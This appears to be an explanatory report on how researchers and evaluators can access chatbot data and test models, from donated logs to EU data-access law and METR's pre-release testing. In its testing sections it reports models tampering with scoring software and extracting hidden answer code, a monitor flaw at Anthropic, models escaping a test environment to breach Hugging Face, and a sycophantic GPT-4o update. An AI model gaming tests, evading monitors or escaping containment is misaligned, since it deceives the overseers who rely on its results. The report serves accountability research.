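Governments already give researchers access to data as sensitive as chat logs. Some American census records are available only in secure rooms. Depending on the data, researchers may need a background check, training and approval from both their university and the Census Bureau. Staff review the results so that no confidential data gets out. Researchers could similarly read chat logs in a secure environment without being able to copy them.

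The company would still decide which records to load, and perhaps which researchers to admit. Lancieri and colleagues note that a census project must not threaten the bureau's "mission and reputation". If a chatbot company copied that rule, it could refuse any study likely to embarrass it, so a university or public body would have to approve projects instead.

OpenAI has worked under restrictions like these. To compare how people in different occupations use ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues needed employment data on about 130,000 users. An outside vendor held it in a "data clean room", where neither side could see the other's records. Six of the paper's authors had to approve each query before the vendor decided whether to run it, and the vendor released no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. The same system could let outsiders query OpenAI's data without seeing the underlying records.

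Researchers can also send their code to the company. They write and test the analysis on invented records with the same layout as the real ones, then the company runs it on the real records and returns the totals. No outsider sees a conversation, so this protects users better than a secure room. But outsiders have to trust that the company ran the code unchanged and on the right records. The 2020 election team faced this problem, and watching a shared screen solved only part of it. A neutral organisation with its own access could run the code instead.

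Even totals can give someone away. If a company publishes the number of suicidal users in a small town one week and again after one resident has closed an account, the difference may reveal that person's state of mind. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. It requires that, for any possible result,

P(result with a person's data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without it)

and the same with the two sides swapped. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about one person. For a simple count of users, the usual method adds a random error that averages 1/ε in size. If ε is 0.1, the average error is 10 users, and 95 per cent of errors are smaller than 30. A count of 1,500 flagged users in a million would hardly change, but a count of 20 in a small group would become useless. Each further question about the same users weakens the protection.

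Adding noise would therefore suit claims about large populations, such as OpenAI's 0.15 per cent figure. It suits Clio less well, because Tamkin and colleagues found such formal guarantees hard to apply to written descriptions. Adding noise also does not correct the classifier's errors.

A third party could choose the sample so that the company couldn't pick convenient cases. NORC's *2020 Election Research Project* describes how the research organisation ran the election project's surveys and obtained participants' consent. NORC surveyed Facebook and Instagram users, its own panel and a random sample of American postal addresses. An address sample doesn't depend on a company's list of accounts. For a chatbot study, a similar organisation could find users by address and ask permission to obtain their logs. People with the most to hide might refuse, and the company would still have to supply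 complete logs for those who agreed.

Meta also planned a two-year pilot to share data for studies of well-being, with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, as the intermediary. The proposals, scientific reviews, analyses and final reports were to be public, so outsiders could at least see what researchers had asked for, but Meta would still hold the original data.

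If a sample must come from the company's own list, outsiders could test the list with planted accounts. They would open 60 accounts, hold scripted conversations and later check whether all 60 appeared on the list. If 5 per cent of accounts were missing at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of their own missing. They could also check how the classifier had labelled the scripted conversations. The company would have to agree to the exercise in advance without learning which accounts were involved.

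## Where else can researchers get real conversations?

Secure rooms, shared code and planted accounts all need the company's cooperation. Researchers can get conversations without it by asking users for them or downloading public collections. In the European Union, researchers also have a legal right to some companies' data. Courts and regulators can force a company to hand over logs, though not to researchers.

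| Route | What it yields | Who is missing | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation by users | Whole chat histories, which researchers can pair with surveys | People who refuse, and most teenagers | Donors agree, but the people they write about do not |
| Public collections | Millions of conversations that anyone can download | Users of the main apps | Nobody can take a conversation back after its release |
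| EU Digital Services Act | In principle, any relevant data the company holds | Users of chatbots the EU has not designated, and probably people outside the EU | Nobody asks the users, but a regulator sets the safeguards |
| Courts and regulators | Large samples of logs, and internal documents | Depends on the order | Nobody asks the users, and few can object |

### Donated conversations

ChatGPT users can export their history as a file, and European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Researchers can ask users to share that file. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people did so through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, recruited through a similar site, Clickworker. *Characterizing Web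 Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extended the method to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and gathered 171,264 conversations from 613 people.

These files contain details that companies leave out of their published totals. ChatGPT's export records when each message was sent and which model replied. Researchers can also survey the donors about how they are doing outside the chat.

The collections are too small to check claims about rare events. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15 per cent, about two of the 1,252 donors would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and any number from zero to four would be unsurprising. Researchers would need about 23,000 randomly chosen users to measure the rate to within 0.05 percentage points. Longer histories from the same donors would cover more weeks without increasing the number of people in the sample.

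Researchers also don't choose donors at random. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which also recruited through Clickworker in those four countries, describes its donors as a convenience sample, with no attempt to balance age, gender, education, or urban and rural residence. Prolific and Clickworker accept only adults, so these collections contain little evidence about teenagers.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured this bias among Character.AI users by comparing survey participants who donated their chats with those who did not. People were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single. They were less likely to donate if they used the chatbot more intensely or had higher well-being. The donated chats over-represented people with lower well-being but under-represented intensive users, so they could overstate or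 understate harm.

The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates each person's chance of donating and then uses that estimate to adjust the results. The correction depends on how well the survey captures people's reasons for refusing. It would probably fail to account for a man who withheld his chats because they were about his wife's illness.

### Logs from people who were harmed

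Ordinary donors include few people in crisis, so some researchers seek them out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines long exchanges in which a user's false beliefs grew with the chatbot's encouragement. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers appealed for volunteers through public announcements and word of mouth. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. In total, they collected logs from 19 users, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

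The team defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the logs. Its labels matched those of most human raters for 77.9 per cent of 560 sampled messages. Two researchers then read every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal but only 82 of the 133 marked violent.

In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages.

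These numbers come from a self-selected group. Everyone in it, or a relative, believed a chatbot had done harm and was willing to share the evidence. The team also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore can't show how common delusional spirals are, and Moore and colleagues don't claim it does. It probably also misses people who are still deluded and see nothing to report.

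The study has no comparison group either. Suppose the researchers had also collected logs from 19 people who talked to GPT-4o just as much and came to no harm. If the chatbot had claimed to have feelings in 18 of those logs too, the claim would not help explain who gets hurt. The result about romantic messages has a similar problem, since people already attached to a chatbot may talk to it for longer whatever it replies.

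The logs are much stronger evidence than a tester's script that these failures happen at all, because a company can dismiss a script as unrealistic. The users in the logs were real, and journalists had confirmed the events described in some of their chats. However, the work was not financially independent of the industry. OpenAI and Google provided free use of their models, and OpenAI also made a gift.

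Researchers can also use donated logs to write better tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, gave them to newer chatbots and examined the replies. The newer chatbots still showed behaviour typical of such spirals. These histories are more realistic than an invented script, but each chatbot had to continue a conversation that another model had already mishandled, so the test doesn't measure whether it would have challenged the user's first odd remark.

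### What donors give away

A ChatGPT export can include the user's name, email address and phone number as well as the conversations. Researchers remove these details with software, which in some projects runs on the donor's computer before anything is uploaded. The Character.AI donors could also read their chats and delete passages.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* tests what ChatGPT histories reveal about donors without their names, by checking inferences against the donors' actual age, gender and country. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), 212 Indian participants donated their Google searches and YouTube histories as well as their chats.

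Donors may also be unable to withdraw their conversations. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that the researchers could not delete a history later, because they would keep no record of whose it was. This protects donors' anonymity, but it gives them only one chance to decide about years of conversations they may not have reread. The friends, partners and colleagues who may appear throughout the chats have no say in the donation.

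To protect donors, Moore and colleagues will not release their logs in full, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* does not share its raw logs with third parties. Other researchers therefore can't fully check the labels, which is also the main complaint about company-run studies. With donated logs, however, donors still have their own chats and can give them to a second team.

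### Public collections

WildChat is the best-known collection that anyone can download. Researchers from Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a web page to users who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. The first full version contained a million conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024, from about 200,000 IP addresses, and later releases added more.

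Its users differ from ChatGPT's. The page was on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, so the team expected many of its users to be developers. It also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own name. Automated filters flagged about a tenth of users' messages as toxic. A researcher who assumed the same rate for ChatGPT could greatly overestimate or underestimate the true figure.

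WildChat's replies also differ from those in the ChatGPT app, because its page called the models through the API. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations, comes partly from a site where people compare chatbots, so many of its users were testing the models. Researchers can use both collections to check whether a classifier recognises things such as requests for medical advice, but not to find out how today's ChatGPT responds to someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

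WildChat's users agreed to publication, and the team removed the personal details it could detect. But people paste letters, CVs and other people's messages into chatbots, and software doesn't catch every personal detail in them. If someone later recognises a conversation, the team can delete its own copy but not the copies others have downloaded.

### A legal right to data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act sets extra rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 40 gives researchers a right to data from them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules, according to the announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

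ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The August designations were still the latest when the law professor Steve Peers (2026) updated his summary, *Digital Services Act*, on 18 October. Claude, Character.AI and the Gemini app are not on the list of designated services.

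Researchers may be able to get data on some other AI products through the designated services that contain them. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, has requested data from Google about AI Overviews, the machine-written answers in its search engine. Grok is part of the social network X, and a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that this makes its case different from ChatGPT's.

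The procedure for requesting non-public data is new. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets it out, and UKE's *Delegated Act on Data Access for Researchers Enters into Force*, from Poland's communications regulator, gives the starting date as 29 October 2025. Ireland's media regulator explains the steps in Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025):

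1. The researcher looks through the catalogue of data that each designated company must publish. Researchers may also request data that is not in it.
2. The researcher writes an application for one company's data. It must show that every applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. It must also disclose who funds the project and promise free publication of the results. Non-profits that do scientific research can qualify, but a journalist with no such affiliation cannot.
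3. The researcher submits the application through an EU website, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. The second regulator makes the decision. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland.
4. The regulator has 80 working days to approve or reject the application, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and the means of access, such as a file transfer or a secure environment.
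5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Under the Act it must also propose an alternative, either another means of access or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator has 15 days to decide.
6. If the company disagrees with that decision, it can request mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

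If every step takes the maximum time and the regulator needs no extension, the process lasts nearly eight months. It could take longer if the company goes to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that a company may be able to challenge the whole request under Irish law.

Under a proportionality test, the regulator also checks whether the researcher needs the requested data, for the requested period, to study a systemic risk in the EU. A request for every European user's chats would almost certainly fail. To check OpenAI's 0.15 per cent figure, a researcher could ask for the classifier's error rates, its labelling instructions and one week's conversations from a few thousand users. The regulation's examples of relevant data include the results of experiments on new features and records of changes to moderation systems. Researchers could use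 these to learn how each version of ChatGPT behaved, without reading anyone's messages.

It is not yet clear whether the right covers ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users, while many conversations involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But Snapchat's designation covers its social network and not its messaging, and OpenAI could cite that precedent. If OpenAI won that argument, researchers could study how ChatGPT picks news sources, but they might not be able to study other conversations, such as those with lonely teenagers.

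Article 40 also gives researchers a right to publicly accessible data. They apply directly to the company and don't need a university post or a regulator's approval. This right matters more for social networks, where people post in public, than for chatbots, where nearly all conversations are private. It could still help people who test chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the Commission found X in breach partly for banning researchers from collecting public data automatically. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's replies to a test account count as public data.

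The right to non-public data has produced very little so far. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's website opened. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application the following February because it failed five of seven conditions, including proof of independence from commercial interests. In May 2026 the Commission and national regulators met the companies to prepare for the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

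Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but AlgorithmWatch announced only that it had requested access. On 16 September Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not approved any application for non-public data. She also called the companies' data catalogues superficial. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises her talk.

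Coimisiún na Meán does not allow successful applicants to show the data to peer reviewers or use it for a second project. Another team that doubts the results would have to submit its own application and wait months.

### Courts and regulators

The largest known handover of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders came from a copyright lawsuit. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI objected that almost all the conversations were irrelevant and that the order invaded users' privacy. The magistrate judge found that removing personal details and applying the court's confidentiality rules gave users enough protection, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

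This sample would be very useful to researchers. It was drawn at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, and if one in 5,000 concerned suicidal planning, it would contain 4,000 such conversations. But the confidentiality rules restrict it to people working on the case, who can't use it for other research. Any findings released at trial will be about copying. The sample also ends before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users.

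Lawsuits by users and bereaved families put some conversations in the public record, because the families often already have the logs and quote them in their complaints. However, lawyers choose the quoted passages to help win the case.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can require companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, profit from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents,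 safeguards and privacy policies.

Independent researchers have no right to see these answers. Federal law limits what the FTC can disclose, so outsiders usually learn only what it puts in a report, a complaint or a settlement. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, and it did not publish its report until September 2024.

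## What do outside testers see before a release?

Studies of chat logs usually find harm after it has happened, but companies can also invite outsiders to test a model before its release, while there is still time to fix or delay it. These testers see things customers don't, such as versions of the model without its safeguards. But they often have only a week or two, and most look for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, rather than harm to ordinary users.

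### From invitation to published result

The company decides whom to invite and what they will test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Outside organisations can run their own tests, review OpenAI's methods and evidence, or supply experts who try the model on tasks from their field and score how well it helps. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI offers to pay them, though some decline payment.

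The company gives outside testers access, usually through the API, to a checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model that may still be in training. Some testers also receive a helpful-only model, which the company has trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Comparing the two versions shows what the safeguards contribute. For example, if the ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a poison but the helpful-only model gives a correct recipe, the refusal is the only protection. If the recipe is wrong, the model's inability to produce a correct one is a second protection. Some testers can also read the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it replies, which may reveal that it has recognised a test or is deliberately doing badly.

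Testers also rely on what the company tells them. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days, but it based its assessment mainly on Anthropic's information. That is a sensible way to use a short period, and METR is open about it, but if Anthropic's scores were wrong, METR's conclusion could be wrong too.

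Finally, the testers write up their results. The company usually reviews the text and includes a summary in its system card, the document it publishes with a new model.

An outside tester's result may describe a version the public never uses. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, but OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released the following April was a different model. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the exact safeguards vary across the models in that family, so a result for one may not hold for another.

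Testers may also examine a version with fewer safeguards than the public gets. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first offered only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public got the same underlying model under the name Fable 5, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model. Testing the less restricted version is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it doesn't test the safeguards that ordinary users depend on.

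### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The conclusions in the table are invented examples for a consumer chatbot.

| Level | What testers get | A conclusion it allows | A conclusion it blocks |
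|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and replies, the chain of thought, helpful-only versions, a switch for the filters, basic information about training and safeguards, at least 20 business days | The filter stops four in five of the model's harmful replies about self-harm | No wording exists that gets past the safeguards |
| 2 | Also further training on the testers' own data, the model's probabilities for each piece of text, the filters' response to each message, and details of the company's test methods | The model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in 1,000 | The model's internal activity shows no sign that it held back during the test |
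| 3 | Also a full view of the model's internal workings, direct access to the filters, complete internal reports, a breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days | The company's published self-harm score matches its internal records | Teenagers who use the product for a year will come to no harm |

The probabilities available at Level 2 can save testers a lot of work. Suppose a chatbot has to answer yes or no to whether a message calls for a crisis referral, and it wrongly answers "no" once in 1,000 times. A tester at Level 1 would have to repeat the question about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error once. At Level 2, the tester can read that probability from a single query. The method works less well for long replies, because a faulty reply can be worded in countless ways.

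Even Level 1 would help people who study consumer chatbots, because it includes performance figures for the company's safety filters. OpenAI left out this kind of information when it estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning.

Companies often give outside testers less time than the Level 1 minimum of 20 business days, which comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock's team found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, or a full view of a closed model's internal workings, though they could judge only from public documents.

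They consider Level 2 clearly feasible for companies, but it has drawbacks. Someone who can see the model's probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, company staff have to supervise the testers, and a longer test can delay a release. A model may also change so much in four weeks that the tested version no longer resembles the released one, so extra time is most useful if testers can rerun their main tests on the final version.

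### The limits of black-box testing

Level 1 is still black-box access, because testers see the model's inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible messages, so they can find failures but can't prove that there are none. The results also depend on which messages the testers think of, and a company that knows the test can train its model to pass those cases without fixing the fault. Testers may also be unable to tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal, but Level 1 solves this problem by letting them switch the filters off.

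With white-box access, which includes the model's internal workings, testers can calculate which changes to a message would do most to defeat a safeguard, instead of guessing. They can also train the model further on a few harmful examples to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and internal test results, which could reveal that a company took shortcuts or knew about a fault.

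An auditor might want to know whether a chatbot flatters users by telling conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. With only black-box access, the auditor can do no more than collect conversations in which the chatbot treats both groups alike. White-box access lets the auditor train a simple classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information on which to base this kind of flattery.

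In practice, this test would rarely be conclusive. A capable chatbot almost certainly encodes a user's politics because it has to process what the user wrote, so finding that information inside the model doesn't prove that it affects the replies. A model that flatters everyone equally could also pass the test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this provides evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Both papers accept that some audits need more, so they disagree less than their emphasis suggests. To check a claim such as "ChatGPT refers suicidal users to help", an auditor needs black-box tests of the finished app, whatever else the company provides. Even full access to the model's internals would not show whether the app's alerts reach parents.

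### How METR's access has changed

METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. Two months later it tested o3 and o4-mini. According to the system card for those models (OpenAI, 2025), METR tested earlier checkpoints for 15 days and received some of OpenAI's own results to help it interpret its findings.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's complaint that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results were closer to a minimum for what the model could do. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the maximum. The same week, TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*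 (2025) reported that eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, had complained of getting "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months.

METR's short test still found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 per cent of its attempts at tasks. In one set of 24 runs, the model successfully tampered with the scoring software five times.

Since then, METR has received more information but not much more time. Before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But in September 2026, METR had only 10 business days, or two calendar weeks, with Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). It had the same amount of time with Mythos 5.1 and about the same with o3.

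### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR (2026) much deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use the final version and a "railfree" one, and could read the model's unedited chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also described incidents that occurred when its own staff used the model.

METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

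| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

All three rules for scoring an attempt in which the model cheated have faults. Counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of solving the task. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

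When METR (2026) introduced this set of 228 tasks in January, only 31 took a person eight hours or more. Suppose a model solves 12 of those 31 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails the other nine. Its success rate is 39 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if METR leaves those attempts out, and 71 per cent if they count as success. The model therefore passes the 50 per cent mark unless cheating counts as failure.

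The weakness was in the tests, so more access would not have solved this problem. METR used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

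Tests for harm to users could become unreliable in a similar way. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. A model that recognises a scripted suicidal crisis as a test might follow its guidelines more carefully than it would with a real user. Testers who can't see the model's chain of thought would be unlikely to notice.

### Government institutes

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tests models before release, and UK AISI does the same in Britain. In December 2024, the two institutes published a joint report on a version of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It sets out their methods and includes results for individual tasks in areas such as software and AI development. The institutes presented it as a partial assessment at one point in time.

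Readers learned less about the institutes' work on o3. The American institute tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities. The British one tested its cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, its autonomy and an early version of its safeguards. OpenAI's system card lists these subjects without results, although it summarises what METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs found.

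Both institutes have had unusually deep access to safety filters. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of their filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and classifier scores. That work dealt with misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but the same arrangement would suit filters that detect suicidal users or estimate age. With the scores and thresholds, an institute could measure how many simulated crises a filter misses and by how much. People who test with invented accounts have to infer this from the chatbot's replies.

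### Self-harm, dependence, minors and flattery

Companies test for harm to ordinary users before a release, but what they publish suggests that they do most of this testing themselves. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 lists child safety and mental health among Anthropic's own standard evaluations, with results comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. It mentions outside testing in connection with AI research. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is similar. It names METR in connection with AI research and lists user wellbeing among Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design, but does not specify what it tested.

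In its general account of outside testing, OpenAI names biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as the key areas for independent evaluation. The list does not include self-harm, emotional dependence, minors or flattery. For mental health and wellbeing, OpenAI refers to its network of physicians and its council of experts, which advise the company. Clinicians graded some of the replies behind OpenAI's October 2025 figures, but OpenAI designed that exercise and published the results. Outsiders may also run unpublished tests for these harms, but the public can't rely on tests it doesn't know about.

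OpenAI's own self-harm scores can look more conclusive than they are. In the o3 system card, an automated grader checked replies for breaches of company policy. On self-harm, o3 scored a perfect 1.00 in both the standard test and a harder one, where the older o1 had scored 0.85. But the card gives the number of prompts for only one category in these tests, extremist propaganda, which had 30. If the self-harm category was as small, o3 could have a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent and still score 1.00.

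Short testing periods explain some of the gap, especially for emotional dependence. The trial by OpenAI and MIT followed people for 28 days, which is longer than METR had to test o3 or either Claude model and may still be too short for dependence to develop. Flattery and replies to people in crisis are easier to test quickly. Transluce used simulated users in its evaluation, so it didn't need to recruit or follow real people. A smaller version could probably run on an unreleased model within a week.

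### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, nine days after publishing the o3 system card, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's account, published that May, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the positive results.

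The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault, because people tend to like flattery. Training may have had the same weakness, because OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse. A tester who turned memory off, as Wang and colleagues did in their comparison of apps and APIs, could have underestimated the problem.

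Outside evaluators mostly test major new models, so they had little chance to catch the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. METR lists a report on GPT-4o from August 2024 but none on the update, and its tests of software skills would probably have missed the flattery anyway.

Regularly testing the live product could have revealed the change quickly. A tester could repeat Wang and colleagues' test of whether a chatbot agrees with both sides of a quarrel. If an update raised the share of quarrels in which it does so from 20 to 40 per cent, the tester would need about 80 quarrels before the update and 80 after it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At Wang and colleagues' pace, each round would take a little over three hours.

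But by then the update would already have reached some users. To catch the fault before release, evaluators would need notice of each update and early access to the new version, even when the company considers the change minor. OpenAI said after the episode that it would treat problems such as flattery as grounds for blocking a release and would let volunteers try some updates first. Volunteers can report that a chatbot has become too eager to please, but to compare the old and new versions on the same 80 quarrels, they would need OpenAI to give them access to both.

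## What do evaluators inside a company see, and who controls what they publish?

An outside tester depends on the company to provide each new version of a chatbot and describe it truthfully. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, and can examine some of its systems and records and question its staff. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators, and both companies have since signed agreements. But the companies can have confidential material removed from the evaluators' reports, and the published plans cover how companies train AI and use it internally, but not how chatbots affect their users.

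### The first visits

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two short trials that came before the promises. Both concerned agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools and that AI companies increasingly use in their own research. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system that monitors Anthropic's agents. In July and August, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

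The March visit uncovered a fault that an outsider would probably have missed. Changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify its agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Consumer products could have similar faults. If an update broke ChatGPT's record of which teenagers' accounts were linked to a parent's, alerts would stop for the affected families. An evaluator who could read the code would be more likely to notice this than one with only ten test accounts.

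The visit to OpenAI was less satisfactory. The evaluators could ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished version could not have caught the problem in this incident, because the models had broken out long before any release.

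### From promise to contract

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give a team such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

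According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets in their reports or take them to rivals. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

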